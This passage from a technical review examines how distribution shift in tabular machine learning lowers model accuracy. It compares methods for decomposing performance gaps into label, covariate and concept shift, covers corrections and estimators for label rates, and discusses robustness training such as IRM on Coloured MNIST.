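A difference in label rates can even reverse which group a model appears to predict better. Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in hospital for intensive-care patients, using the public part of the eICU dataset. Accuracy was higher for African American patients than for white patients. They then reweighted both groups to the same death rates and averaged performance over the range between the groups' actual rates. After this adjustment, the predictions were worse for African American patients, so the difference in death rates accounted for more than all of their apparent advantage.

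Flores and colleagues caution that the public sample is too small to support conclusions about the full dataset. About 10% of patients died and about 10% were African American, so the comparison is based on few deaths. In the full data, they found that predictions were of similar quality for the two groups and that most of the remaining difference in clinical usefulness came from the groups' death rates.

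### Nine foundation models measured by ROC-AUC

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* measures its gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC, so a change in label rates alone could not have produced them. The study ran each model five times with its default settings and no further training. Two of the nine models, TabFM and LimiX, needed too much memory to run on Voting.

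Childhood Lead had the largest gaps, HELOC intermediate ones and Voting the smallest. The accuracy gap on Childhood Lead seemed to come entirely from the change in label rates. All twelve methods in the original study scored the same as a model that always answers "no", and the gap equalled the rise in the share of children with high lead levels. The ROC-AUC results suggest that something else changes too, and that models rank children from poorer households less reliably than children from better-off ones. Accuracy could not have revealed this, because a model that answers "no" for every child doesn't use its ranking.

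The paper concludes instead that its results reinforce label shift as the most relevant type of shift for these models, but this doesn't fit its own evidence. Of the three tasks, HELOC has by far the largest change in label rate and is the one the paper labels "label shift", yet its gaps were smaller than Childhood Lead's. ROC-AUC is also the wrong metric for the claim, since it is designed to ignore changes in label rate. The paper likewise reads a large drop on HELOC by one model, Mitra, as sensitivity to label shift. But a drop in ROC-AUC means that Mitra ranks borrowers worse within the new group, and a higher default rate does not by itself cause that.

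The paper also reports that every model degraded under shift, but by its own sign convention some models had slightly negative gaps, meaning they did better on the new data. Its comparison by type of pretraining is also hard to interpret. The average gap was 0.019 for models it classes as pretrained on real data and 0.012 for those pretrained on synthetic data, but the "real" group includes TabFM, which the paper elsewhere describes as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

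Even the order of the three tasks is uncertain. The familiar test set for Childhood Lead has 1,476 children, of whom about 43 have high lead levels. With so few positive cases, the usual formula gives ROC-AUC a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.045, so a gap of 0.06 is within two standard errors of zero. HELOC's familiar test set has about 71 positive cases and a similar standard error. Repeating each model with five random seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, and neither does agreement between nine models, because every run uses the same test children. The Voting data are much larger, but they are a different sample from TableShift's, with 37,548 training examples instead of 4,159. A firmer test would pool the familiar children across several random splits, so that the ID score is based on more than 43 positive cases.

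## Can a gap be divided among its causes?

An analyst can split a gap by label because both labels occur in both domains. Splitting it by input is harder because some inputs may occur in only one domain. The analyst must compare the model's errors on the same inputs in each domain to tell whether it fails because the inputs are different or because the same inputs now have different labels. There are several methods for handling this, but they can produce very different results for the same data. The results also depend on how the analyst factors the data, which helps explain why the findings of two large studies of tabular data seem to conflict on how much concept shift matters.

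### Comparing errors on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduce a third distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both domains. If p(x) and q(x) are the input distributions of the familiar and the new domain, the shared distribution is

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

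Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x in the familiar domain, and R_Q(x) its error rate on the same input in the new one. The model gives the same answer to x in both places, so these two rates can differ only if p(y given x) differs. The rise in the overall error rate then splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs: familiar to shared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{p(y \mid x)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs: shared to new}}.$$

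The first term is large if the inputs that the domains share are harder for the model than familiar inputs in general. In the middle term, the inputs stay the same and only their relation to the label changes, so it measures concept shift. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the new domain but rare or absent in the familiar one.

Nobody can collect data from the shared distribution directly, so the method reweights the data from each domain:

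1. Train a classifier to tell, from the input alone, which domain an example came from.
2. Weight each familiar example by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new example by the probability that it is familiar. (Unequal sample sizes require a correction.)
3. Compute the model's weighted error rate in each domain. These estimate the averages of R_P and R_Q over the shared inputs.
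4. Put the four error rates in order (familiar, familiar reweighted, new reweighted, new) and subtract each from the next.

The method needs labels from both domains, but the new domain only has to supply enough for testing a model, not for training one.

In their main example, Cai and colleagues trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict from census answers whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The three terms were 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 percentage points, with standard errors of up to about one point. (They add up to 8.42 instead of 9 because the published accuracies are rounded.) The change in p(y given x), which is the 6.29-point term, therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the drop.

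Cai and colleagues knew the cause because they had created it by withholding each person's education from the model. People in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment, so two people whose other census answers are identical have different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included reached 70% in Maryland. Whether a difference counts as concept shift therefore depends on the model's inputs. If education were included, this difference between the states would count mainly as covariate shift.

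The table gives this result and four others from the paper, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Shift | Inputs: familiar to shared | p(y given x) | Inputs: shared to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, trained only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
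| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The size of each term can suggest a remedy. For the model trained only on young people, training on new data from people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, the training set already contained older people, and reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

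In the satellite task, a network trained on images from before 2013 classifies land use in images from 2016 onwards. DANN, the adversarial alignment method, also had access to unlabelled images from the later period. Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to each network's internal features instead of the raw images. As intended, alignment cut the loss from shifted features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the p(y given x) term rose from about zero to 5.3 points, because the aligned features no longer had the same relation to the label in both periods. The total gap was 7.0 points for DANN and 7.4 for ordinary training, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images.

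The method fails if the two domains share no inputs. It handles only metrics that average over examples, so it works for accuracy but not F1. Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into how a loss divides between the two input terms, since that division is partly arbitrary.

### Shapley values and a hierarchical split

How much accuracy one change costs can depend on which other changes have already happened. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the separate distributions that generate the data. For a set C of them, let V(C) be the change in error when only the distributions in C take their new form. With two players, p(x) and p(y given x), the share of the second is

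$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,V(\{y|x\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[V(\{x,\; y|x\}) - V(\{x\})\big],$$

which averages its effect when it changes first and when it changes second. The method estimates each V by reweighting the familiar examples, again with the help of classifiers that tell the domains apart. With n players there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, so long lists need approximations.

The method requires labelled samples from both domains and a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. Zhang and colleagues assume that the graph is correct, that it leaves out no variable, and that the distributions it implies shift independently. They also assume that anything that can occur in the new domain can occur in the familiar one. These are strong assumptions, and the employment example would violate them because it has a missing variable.

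Zhang and colleagues justify the graph with a case where the data alone can't determine the attribution. A model predicts y as φx, and its loss is the squared error. In one version, y causes x, and the mean of y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, x causes y, and the mean of x moves by the same amount. The loss changes by (1−φ)²(μ₂²−μ₁²) in both, but the first change is a label shift and the second is a covariate shift. The analyst can tell which one occurred only by knowing how the data arise.

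Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, aim for similar detail without a full causal graph. Their motivating example is a model that predicts hospital readmission, trained on patients in general and then applied to patients with heart failure. The analyst first divides the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and the remaining variables Z, such as diagnosis codes. The data distribution then factors as

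$$p(W)\,p(Z \mid W)\,p(Y \mid W,Z).$$

Replacing the familiar version of each factor with the new one, from left to right, gives three changes in loss that add up to the gap. A second level of analysis measures how well a shift in only some of the variables would explain how the loss changes across different kinds of patient, and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among individual variables. Feng and colleagues provide this breakdown for the second and third factors but not for p(W).

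A hospital might find from the result that a few diagnosis codes account for most of the second term. It could then check whether the patients differ or the two departments only record diagnoses differently. The method also gives confidence intervals, which matter when labels from the new domain are scarce. It still relies on causal assumptions, because its partial shifts of Z treat the chosen variables as coming before the others, and the analyst must decide what belongs in W.

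### One shift, several answers

The medical test from the discussion of label rates shows how much these methods can disagree. Its accuracy fell by seven points when the share of sick patients rose from 10% to 30%, purely because of the label shift. But p(y given x), with the test result as x, also changed. The chance that a patient is sick rose from 57% to 84% after a positive result and from 4% to 15% after a negative one.

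The next table divides the seven lost points in five ways, calculated from the formulas above.

| Method | Label rate | Inputs | p(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distribution, applied to labels | 7.0 | – | – |
| Shapley values, label causes input | 7.0 | – | – |
| Shared distribution, applied to inputs | – | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Shapley values, input causes label | – | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Hierarchical split, test result as W | – | 4.2 | 2.8 |

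The first row uses an option from Cai and colleagues in which the label takes the place of the input throughout. An analyst could truthfully report that this gap is entirely label shift, mostly concept shift or mostly covariate shift. For a disease and its test, the first two rows are the sensible choices because the disease causes the test result. The causal order is much less clear for income and census answers.

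### How common is concept shift?

The largest application of the shared-distribution method is in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, where Liu, Wang and colleagues present the WhyShift benchmark. WhyShift has five tabular datasets, three from the US census survey and two on traffic accidents and taxi trips. Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods with 200 configurations each, more than 86,000 models in total. They then took the best XGBoost model in each setting and divided its drop in accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in p(y given x).

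The table shows seven settings. The last column gives R² for a straight line relating a model's accuracy in the new domain to its accuracy in the familiar one.

| Task and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share from p(y given x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
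| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues chose these settings to cover a wide range, so the table doesn't show how common each kind of shift is. Their evidence on that comes from 169 pairs of domains with drops of more than eight points. In 87.2% of the pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction), a change in p(y given x) accounted for more than half of the drop. They suspect that tabular datasets often lack important inputs, as in the employment example, whereas an image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

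The R² column also shows that OOD accuracy does not always follow ID accuracy along a line. The line fits fairly well in the two settings where the drop comes mostly from changes in the inputs, and poorly in the other five. Two settings, one of them artificial, are too few to establish a rule. The pattern is plausible, though, because when p(y given x) changes, some of what a model learned from familiar data becomes wrong in the new domain, and a model that learned it more thoroughly may gain nothing there.

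An analyst who knows that p(y given x) has changed still has to decide what to do about it. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues therefore trained one model on each domain, weighting both towards shared inputs, and used a small decision tree to find where the models' predictions differed most. The tree picked out college-educated people in management, business and education jobs, which suggests whose data to collect first.

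### What TableShift's measures can detect

On TableShift, by contrast, Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between gaps and concept shift. But their concept measure, as noted earlier, uses no labels from the new domain. It compares a network's activations on familiar and new inputs:

$$\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\big),$$

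where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations in each domain.

Refining the formula cannot make up for the missing labels without further assumptions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) explain why with an extreme case in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. If two domains have identical inputs, unlabelled data show no change, but the labels in the new domain could be anything.

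The measure's values also cannot be compared across tasks, because each task has its own network, with its own size and weights. The value is 13.4 million for Unemployment and 1.4 for Income, although both tasks come from the same census survey.

Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between this measure and their measure of covariate shift. They suggest, as an exploratory finding, that any part of the gaps not explained by ID accuracy and label rates may come mainly from covariate shift rather than concept shift. But the correlation depends almost entirely on the two intensive-care tasks. Over the other thirteen tasks it is −0.13, a figure dominated by the unemployment task. The rank correlation over the same thirteen, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is 0.75. The two measures therefore broadly agree on which tasks have large shifts, as one would expect if both respond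 mainly to changes in the inputs. This agreement gives no reason to prefer one explanation of the gaps over the other. Gardner and colleagues say that their measures can't provide direct evidence about whether any type of shift causes a change in performance.

A second invented example shows how these measures work on a pure concept shift. Suppose half the adults in each of two states have a degree. In the first state, 80% of graduates and 20% of other adults earn more than $50,000. In the second, the figures are 50% and 10%. A model that predicts an income above $50,000 only for graduates is right 80% of the time in the first state and 70% in the second.

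The inputs have the same distribution in both states, so the shared-distribution method attributes all ten lost points to p(y given x). TableShift's concept measure would be zero, because identical inputs produce identical activations. But the share of high earners falls from 50% to 30%, which gives a label-change score of 0.2² = 0.04, higher than in all but three of TableShift's fifteen tasks. On Gardner and colleagues' measures, this pure concept shift would look like a substantial label shift, even though the label-rate part of the gap is zero because the model's sensitivity and specificity in the first state are equal.

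The medical test shows the reverse, since WhyShift's method, applied to inputs, attributes more than three-quarters of a pure label shift to p(y given x). So TableShift and WhyShift could be describing the same events. When p(y given x) changes, the label rate usually changes too, and TableShift records the change in the label rate while WhyShift records the change in p(y given x).

Public Health Insurance, the TableShift task with the largest change in label rate, may be a real case of this. Its new domain is people with disabilities. In the United States a disability can itself qualify a person for public insurance, so two people of the same age and income may have very different chances of coverage if only one has a disability. That would be a change in p(y given x), but it would appear in the data as a change in label rate. Applying the shared-distribution method to TableShift twice,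 once with the inputs and once with the label, would show how many of its gaps can be described both ways.

The samples also differ. WhyShift's count covers only drops of more than eight points, while tuned tree models lost less than eight points on eleven of TableShift's fifteen tasks. Neither study can show how common concept shift is in tabular data generally.

### Detecting harmful shifts without labels

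All three decompositions need labels from the new domain, which may arrive late or never. Chen and colleagues show that unlabelled data can be enough if the shift is simple. In a sparse joint shift, the label and a few inputs change together, while the distribution of the remaining inputs, given those few and the label, stays the same. For example, customers might start leaving a company more often in some states and less often in others, while leavers and stayers in each state otherwise look as they did before. If the remaining inputs differ enough between these groups, the analyst can use their new distribution to infer how the label and the shifted inputs have changed. On real shifts, an algorithm based on this idea reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But the analyst can't check without labels that the shift is sparse.

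A more modest aim is to detect that accuracy has fallen without explaining why. *When to Trust a PFN* proposes CALD, which does this for the pretrained tabular models TabPFN and TabICL. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to classify a small set of labelled familiar examples correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions on a new, unlabelled batch. These two goals conflict less when the batch is very different from the familiar data, so the loss on the labelled examples falls further than it would with a similar batch. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is lower than in 95% of trials with familiar batches.

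The paper tests CALD on 14 datasets and counts a shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than 4.8 points. The averages below are calculated from its results. The simple baseline monitors only the probability that a model assigns to its top answer.

| Detector | Alarm on harmful shifts (7 datasets) | Silence on harmless shifts (7 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
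| Simple confidence baseline | 95% | 45% |

With TabICL, CALD catches harmful shifts as reliably as the baseline and raises fewer false alarms, but false alarms are still common. On readmission data for diabetic patients, it raised an alarm every time even though accuracy was 2.3 points higher on the new patients. With TabPFN, it caught only 19% of the shifted batches in the tumour data. These results may also slightly overstate CALD's performance, because the learning rate for each dataset was chosen using known shifted data, which a real user wouldn't have. The paper reports similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

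CALD guarantees a low rate of false alarms only when the inputs haven't shifted, and the paper places pure label shift and concept shift outside its scope. In the two-state example, CALD would receive the same mix of graduates and other adults from both states, so it would have no basis for an alarm even though accuracy fell by ten points.

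## Can correcting for label rates close the gap?

When only the label rate has changed, a user can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it, using just the old and new label rates. This can recover much of the lost accuracy, though often not all of it, and it makes the probabilities worse if the label rate changed for a different reason. The new rate is often hard to find because data from a new domain rarely come with labels.

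### The odds correction

Let r be the share of positive examples in the familiar data and r' their share in the new domain. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an example with inputs x is positive:

$$\frac{p(y{=}1 \mid x)}{p(y{=}0 \mid x)} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{p(x \mid y{=}1)}{p(x \mid y{=}0)}.$$

Under pure label shift, p(x given y) stays the same, so only the first factor changes. Therefore

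$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{r'/(1-r')}{r/(1-r)}.$$

In HELOC, where the positive share rises from 25.5% to 56.9%, the multiplier is 1.320/0.342 = 3.86. A borrower with a score of 0.40 has odds of 0.667. Multiplying by 3.86 gives odds of 2.57, or a probability of about 0.72, so the model's prediction changes from "no" to "yes". The same happens to every borrower with an old score between 0.206 and 0.5, so the correction has the effect of lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.206.

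With more than two labels, the rule multiplies each label's probability by w(y), its new share divided by its old share, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) gives the ratio of new to old probability as w(y)/Z(x), where dividing by Z(x) is the rescaling step.

### How much accuracy comes back

A hypothetical credit model illustrates what the correction can achieve. Its scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for borrowers who keep up their payments and 1 for those who fall behind, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy for three ways of setting the threshold.

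| Threshold set for | Familiar data, 25.5% positive | New domain, 56.9% positive | New domain, 10% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar rate | 77.4 | 56.7 | 87.6 |
| The actual rate in each domain | 77.4 | 69.8 | 90.1 |
| The worst possible rate | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

With HELOC's label rates, the uncorrected model loses 20.7 points, and the correction recovers 13.1 of them. No threshold can recover the other 7.6, because the task has become harder. Always guessing the more common label is right three-quarters of the time when three-quarters of borrowers have that label, but only about half the time when the split is close to even.

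Sometimes the correction recovers none of the lost accuracy. The medical test discussed earlier, which catches 60% of sick patients and clears 95% of healthy ones, lost seven points of accuracy when the share of sick patients rose from 10% to 30%. The correction updates the chance of disease to 84% after a positive result and 15% after a negative one. Neither probability has crossed 50%, so every decision stays the same and the seven-point gap remains.

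If the new label rate is known, perhaps from a disease registry or a lender's past experience with similar customers, the correction needs nothing else. A rough figure may be enough. In the credit example, assuming a rate of 50% instead of 56.9% still gives 69.1% accuracy. On the real HELOC data, a bank that knew only that most new borrowers would fall behind could get 56.9% accuracy by predicting that all of them would, compared with XGBoost's 43.1%.

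But knowing the new rate doesn't show why it changed. The disease in the earlier example affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and a larger share of older patients raises the overall rate from 20% to 26%. The old probabilities are still right, but the odds correction would raise them to 38% and 14%. One check is to average the model's uncorrected probabilities over the new patients. For this disease, the average is 26%, which matches the known rate, so no correction is needed. For the medical test, the average is only 15.8% when the true rate is 30%.

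### Estimating the new rate without labels

Two established methods can estimate the new label rate from unlabelled examples from the new domain. Both assume that p(x given y) has not changed.

The confusion-matrix method of Lipton et al. (2018) works from the model's yes-or-no answers:

1. On labelled familiar data that the model didn't train on, measure its sensitivity s and specificity t.
2. Run the model on the new examples and record the share q that it calls positive.
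3. Solve q = r's + (1−r')(1−t) for the new rate:

$$r' = \frac{q-(1-t)}{s+t-1}.$$

At the new hospital, the medical test comes back positive for 21.5% of patients. The formula gives (0.215 − 0.05)/0.55 = 0.30, the correct rate. With more than two labels, the same calculation requires inverting the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true label.

The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it fails if the matrix has no inverse. For two labels, this happens when s + t = 1. A model that always predicts the same label meets this condition, so the method would fail for many of the TableShift models. For weak models, the method also magnifies errors in q. Cheng and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy for CatBoost on Diabetes that implies s + t − 1 is about 0.11, so an error of one percentage point in q would shift the estimated diabetes rate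 by about nine percentage points.

The expectation-maximisation (EM) method of Saerens et al. (2002) uses the probabilities instead:

1. Start by assuming that the new rate equals the old one.
2. Apply the odds correction for the assumed rate to every new example.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and take the result as the next assumed rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate settles.

For the medical test, EM's estimates rise from 10% to 15.8%, 20.6%, 24.0% and eventually 30%. The final estimate is the label rate that makes the new inputs most likely if the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for instance, about 40% of examples with a score of 0.40 are positive. A miscalibrated model might report an 80% chance of disease after a positive result and 2% after a negative one, when the true chances at the first hospital are 57% and 4%. Its scores would still average out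 to about the right rate there, but EM would settle on 24% at the second hospital instead of 30%.

Violations of the main assumption can cause larger errors. In the example with older and younger patients, EM would estimate that 100% of the new hospital's patients are sick, when the true rate is 26%. Under label shift, the share of older patients could never exceed 75%, their share among the sick at the first hospital. At the new hospital it is 80%, and EM comes closest to that by assuming that everyone is sick.

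Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, adjust the estimated label rate after each new example instead of processing the whole set at once. They report better results than earlier maximum-likelihood methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but they still assume that p(x given y) is fixed.

### When the assumption holds only roughly

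In practice, label rates rarely change without other things changing too. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. To test such cases, they built a benchmark of 14 datasets with 56 pairs of familiar and new domains, where examples with the same label already look different in the two domains. For each pair, they also resampled the new domain to vary its label rates by different amounts, producing 560 shifts in total.

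Garg and colleagues tested 13 domain adaptation methods, which train on or adjust to unlabelled examples from the new domain. Many beat ordinary training when label rates changed little, but almost all did worse than ordinary training when the rates changed severely. Earlier work had shown this for adversarial alignment, which pushes a model to predict each label as often in one domain as in the other. Garg and colleagues found the same weakness in methods that train a model on its own predictions and in methods that adjust a model after training.

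They then added two corrections to each method:

1. Balance the labels in the familiar training data. Before each pass through the data, use the model's current predictions to draw a roughly balanced sample of new examples too.
2. After training, estimate the new label rates and multiply the model's probabilities by them. (Balancing has already removed the old rates, so there is no need to divide by them.)

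Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when label rates had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when label rates had stayed the same. For three of the methods, the second step slightly lowered accuracy when label rates had changed little or not at all. So the correction can help even when p(x given y) has changed somewhat, although Garg and colleagues note that the quality of the estimates depends on how it has changed. Their results were also worse than they could achieve with the true label rates.

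The largest gains come from extreme changes in label rates. At the most severe setting, on a yes-or-no task that starts out balanced, one label would make up more than 90% of the new examples in about six draws out of ten. None of TableShift's tasks has a change that large. Only two of the 14 datasets used to test the corrections are tabular, one on income and one on hospital readmission. On these two, using labelled target data to decide when to stop training changed accuracy by about 8 points, as much as many of the gains from the corrections.

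Later work on adjusting trained models reports similar benefits. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2025) reports accuracy gains of 5 to 18% under label shift on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and no loss when label rates stayed the same. *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation* (He and Shi) addresses tabular data, in the case where the user has unlabelled new data but no longer has the training data or its label rates. The method estimates both the old and new label rates, and also tries to adjust for changes in the inputs.

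### With no information about the new domain

TableShift's setup ruled all of this out because it assumed that nothing was known about the new domain and gave the methods no unlabelled examples from it. Its two label-robust methods therefore had to be trained for the worst label mix. The last row of the credit table shows the ideal outcome of this approach. Accuracy is 69.1% whatever the label rate, so the gap is zero, but accuracy on familiar data is 8.3 points lower than the uncorrected model's. In the new domain, this approach is more accurate than the uncorrected model only if the positive rate rises above about 38%. If the rate falls to 10%, the approach is 18.5 points less accurate.

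Gardner and colleagues write that label-robust methods often lowered both ID and OOD accuracy. Label Group DRO clearly did so on the nine tasks compared earlier, scoring more than 1.5 points below the plain MLP on both. Adversarial label DRO was within 0.3 points of the MLP, a difference too small to show which is more accurate.

Neither method helped, probably for several reasons. On eight of the nine tasks the label rate changed by less than eight points, so hedging against a change could help only a little. Gardner and colleagues also selected settings by ID accuracy, which favoured models that hedged less. And Label Group DRO balances the average loss on each label, which is not the same as balancing accuracy, as its result on Public Health Insurance suggests.

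*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss in an unseen domain by the loss in the training domains plus two terms, one for features and one for label rates. The label-rate term multiplies the size of the change in each label's share by the model's loss on that label, then adds the results. For the medical test, with errors as the loss, the term is 0.2 × (0.40 + 0.05), or nine percentage points, while the error rate actually rises by seven. To shrink this term, Yeom and colleagues use just the ordinary training loss, since a model that makes few errors on either label loses little accuracy when the labels' shares change.

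They also propose an alignment loss to control the feature term, but their bound doesn't show that it works. In the bound, a distance between feature distributions is at most the alignment loss plus other terms, including the diameter of the feature space. That distance can never exceed the diameter, so the bound would hold however poorly the features were aligned.

DistPFN takes a different approach and adjusts each prediction using only the training label rate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, designed it for pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN, which they found lean too heavily towards the most common label in the table they are given. If p̂(y) is the model's probability for a label, the adjusted probability is

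$$\tilde p(y) \propto \hat p(y) \times \frac{\hat p(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}.$$

DistPFN applies the odds correction using the model's own prediction in place of the unknown new label rate. A variant, DistPFN-T, softens that prediction by an amount that depends on how far it is from the training label rate.

Lee and colleagues tested both on 253 datasets. They left the test data unchanged and resampled the training data to make rare labels more common. A parameter β controls the strength of the shift. A label that makes up 80% of a two-label test set would make up 20% of the training data at β = 1 and about 0.1% at β = 5. The table shows TabPFN v2's accuracy in per cent.

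| Correction | No shift | Average under shift | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 77.5 | 72.7 |
| EM | 80.1 | 78.6 | – |
| Confusion matrix | 80.5 | 78.9 | – |
| DistPFN | 81.8 | 78.9 | 76.9 |
| DistPFN-T | 81.8 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| True test label rates | 81.8 | 79.6 | 78.4 |

Most of these figures come from an unofficial summary that Paper Notes published under the paper's title. The shift-strength columns in the summary's main table appear to be off by one place, since the row averages are correct only after moving them back. That error probably explains the summary's claim that, at β = 5, DistPFN-T beats a correction using the true label rates. The 77.6% for DistPFN-T comes from a separate listing of the paper's results.

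Under shift, DistPFN does about as well as the two estimation methods, and it avoids their losses of 1.3 to 1.7 points when there is no shift. But even correcting with the true label rates recovers only about half of the average loss. The test data are the same throughout, so a harder test can't explain the rest. Resampling probably also leaves the model with fewer distinct examples of some labels.

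The benchmark also suits DistPFN's built-in assumption. For two labels, the formula makes the same decisions as an odds correction to a rate halfway, in log odds, between the training rate and 50%. With HELOC's training rate of 25.5%, that rate is 36.9%. In the credit example, this correction would raise accuracy from 56.7% to 64.3% when the true new rate is 56.9%, but lower it from 87.6% to 81.3% when the true rate is 10%. It would also lower accuracy on familiar data by 1.7 points. DistPFN showed no average loss across 253 datasets, but it could still lose accuracy on individual ones.

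Paper Notes lists smaller gains for DistPFN-T on two TableShift tasks, from 79.5% to 79.9% on Income and from 58.9% to 60.0% on Diabetes. The Diabetes figures are unlikely to be ordinary accuracy on the original test set, because always answering "no" scores 82.6% there.

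## Why can training for robustness lower in-distribution accuracy?

On the nine TableShift tasks compared earlier, all seven methods that need domain labels had lower ID and OOD accuracy than the plain MLP. A robustness method can lose ID accuracy for at least four reasons. It may stop using a feature that helps on ID data, align domains that should differ, prepare for a worst case that doesn't occur, or fail to fit the data. Only some of these changes can also raise OOD accuracy.

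### Giving up a useful but unstable feature

Coloured MNIST, an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits, isolates the case where the loss buys something. The model has to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The data come about in three steps:

1. Label each image "low" or "high" according to its digit, then flip the label at random for 25% of the images.
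2. Colour each training image red or green, so that the colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other.
3. Colour the test images so that the colour matches the label for only 10% of them.

Because of the flipped labels, a model that identifies every digit correctly has 75% accuracy in any domain. The table compares it with a model that uses only the colour, assuming the training domains are the same size.

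| Feature used | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85 | 10 | −75 |
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 0 |

Switching from colour to shape lowers ID accuracy by 10 points and raises OOD accuracy by 65 points. Combining the two features can't prevent the drop in ID accuracy. When they disagree, colour is right more often in the training domains, so always following colour is the most accurate rule in those domains.

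Whether switching from colour to shape is worthwhile depends on the new domain. Colour still predicts the label better than shape wherever it matches the label more than 75% of the time. If the model might face either familiar data or the fully reversed domain, shape has higher expected accuracy when the chance of the reversed domain is above 10/75, or about 13%.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks on this task ten times with each method and obtained these average accuracies:

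| Training | Training domains (%) | Test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Compared with ordinary training, IRM lost 16.6 points of accuracy in the training domains and gained 49.8 in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 87.4% in the training domains, above the 85% that is the highest accuracy expected of any model on new images from those domains, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels. The greyscale network gets no colour information, yet it beat IRM by 2.7 points in the training domains and 6.1 in the test domain. Some of IRM's loss must therefore have a cause other than ignoring colour, because a network that still used some colour would do better than the greyscale one in the training domains.

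The 10-point loss comes entirely from the flipped labels. Without them, shape would always predict the label, and a model that switched from colour to shape would gain 15 points of ID accuracy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied easier tasks like this, where the stable features fully determine the label. A model trained in the ordinary way can still rely on a spurious feature in such tasks. In one digit task, they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, and a linear classifier's OOD accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation in training. They trace the failure to two kinds of imbalance that the correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical, and prove that linear models ignore the spurious feature in these tasks when neither is present.

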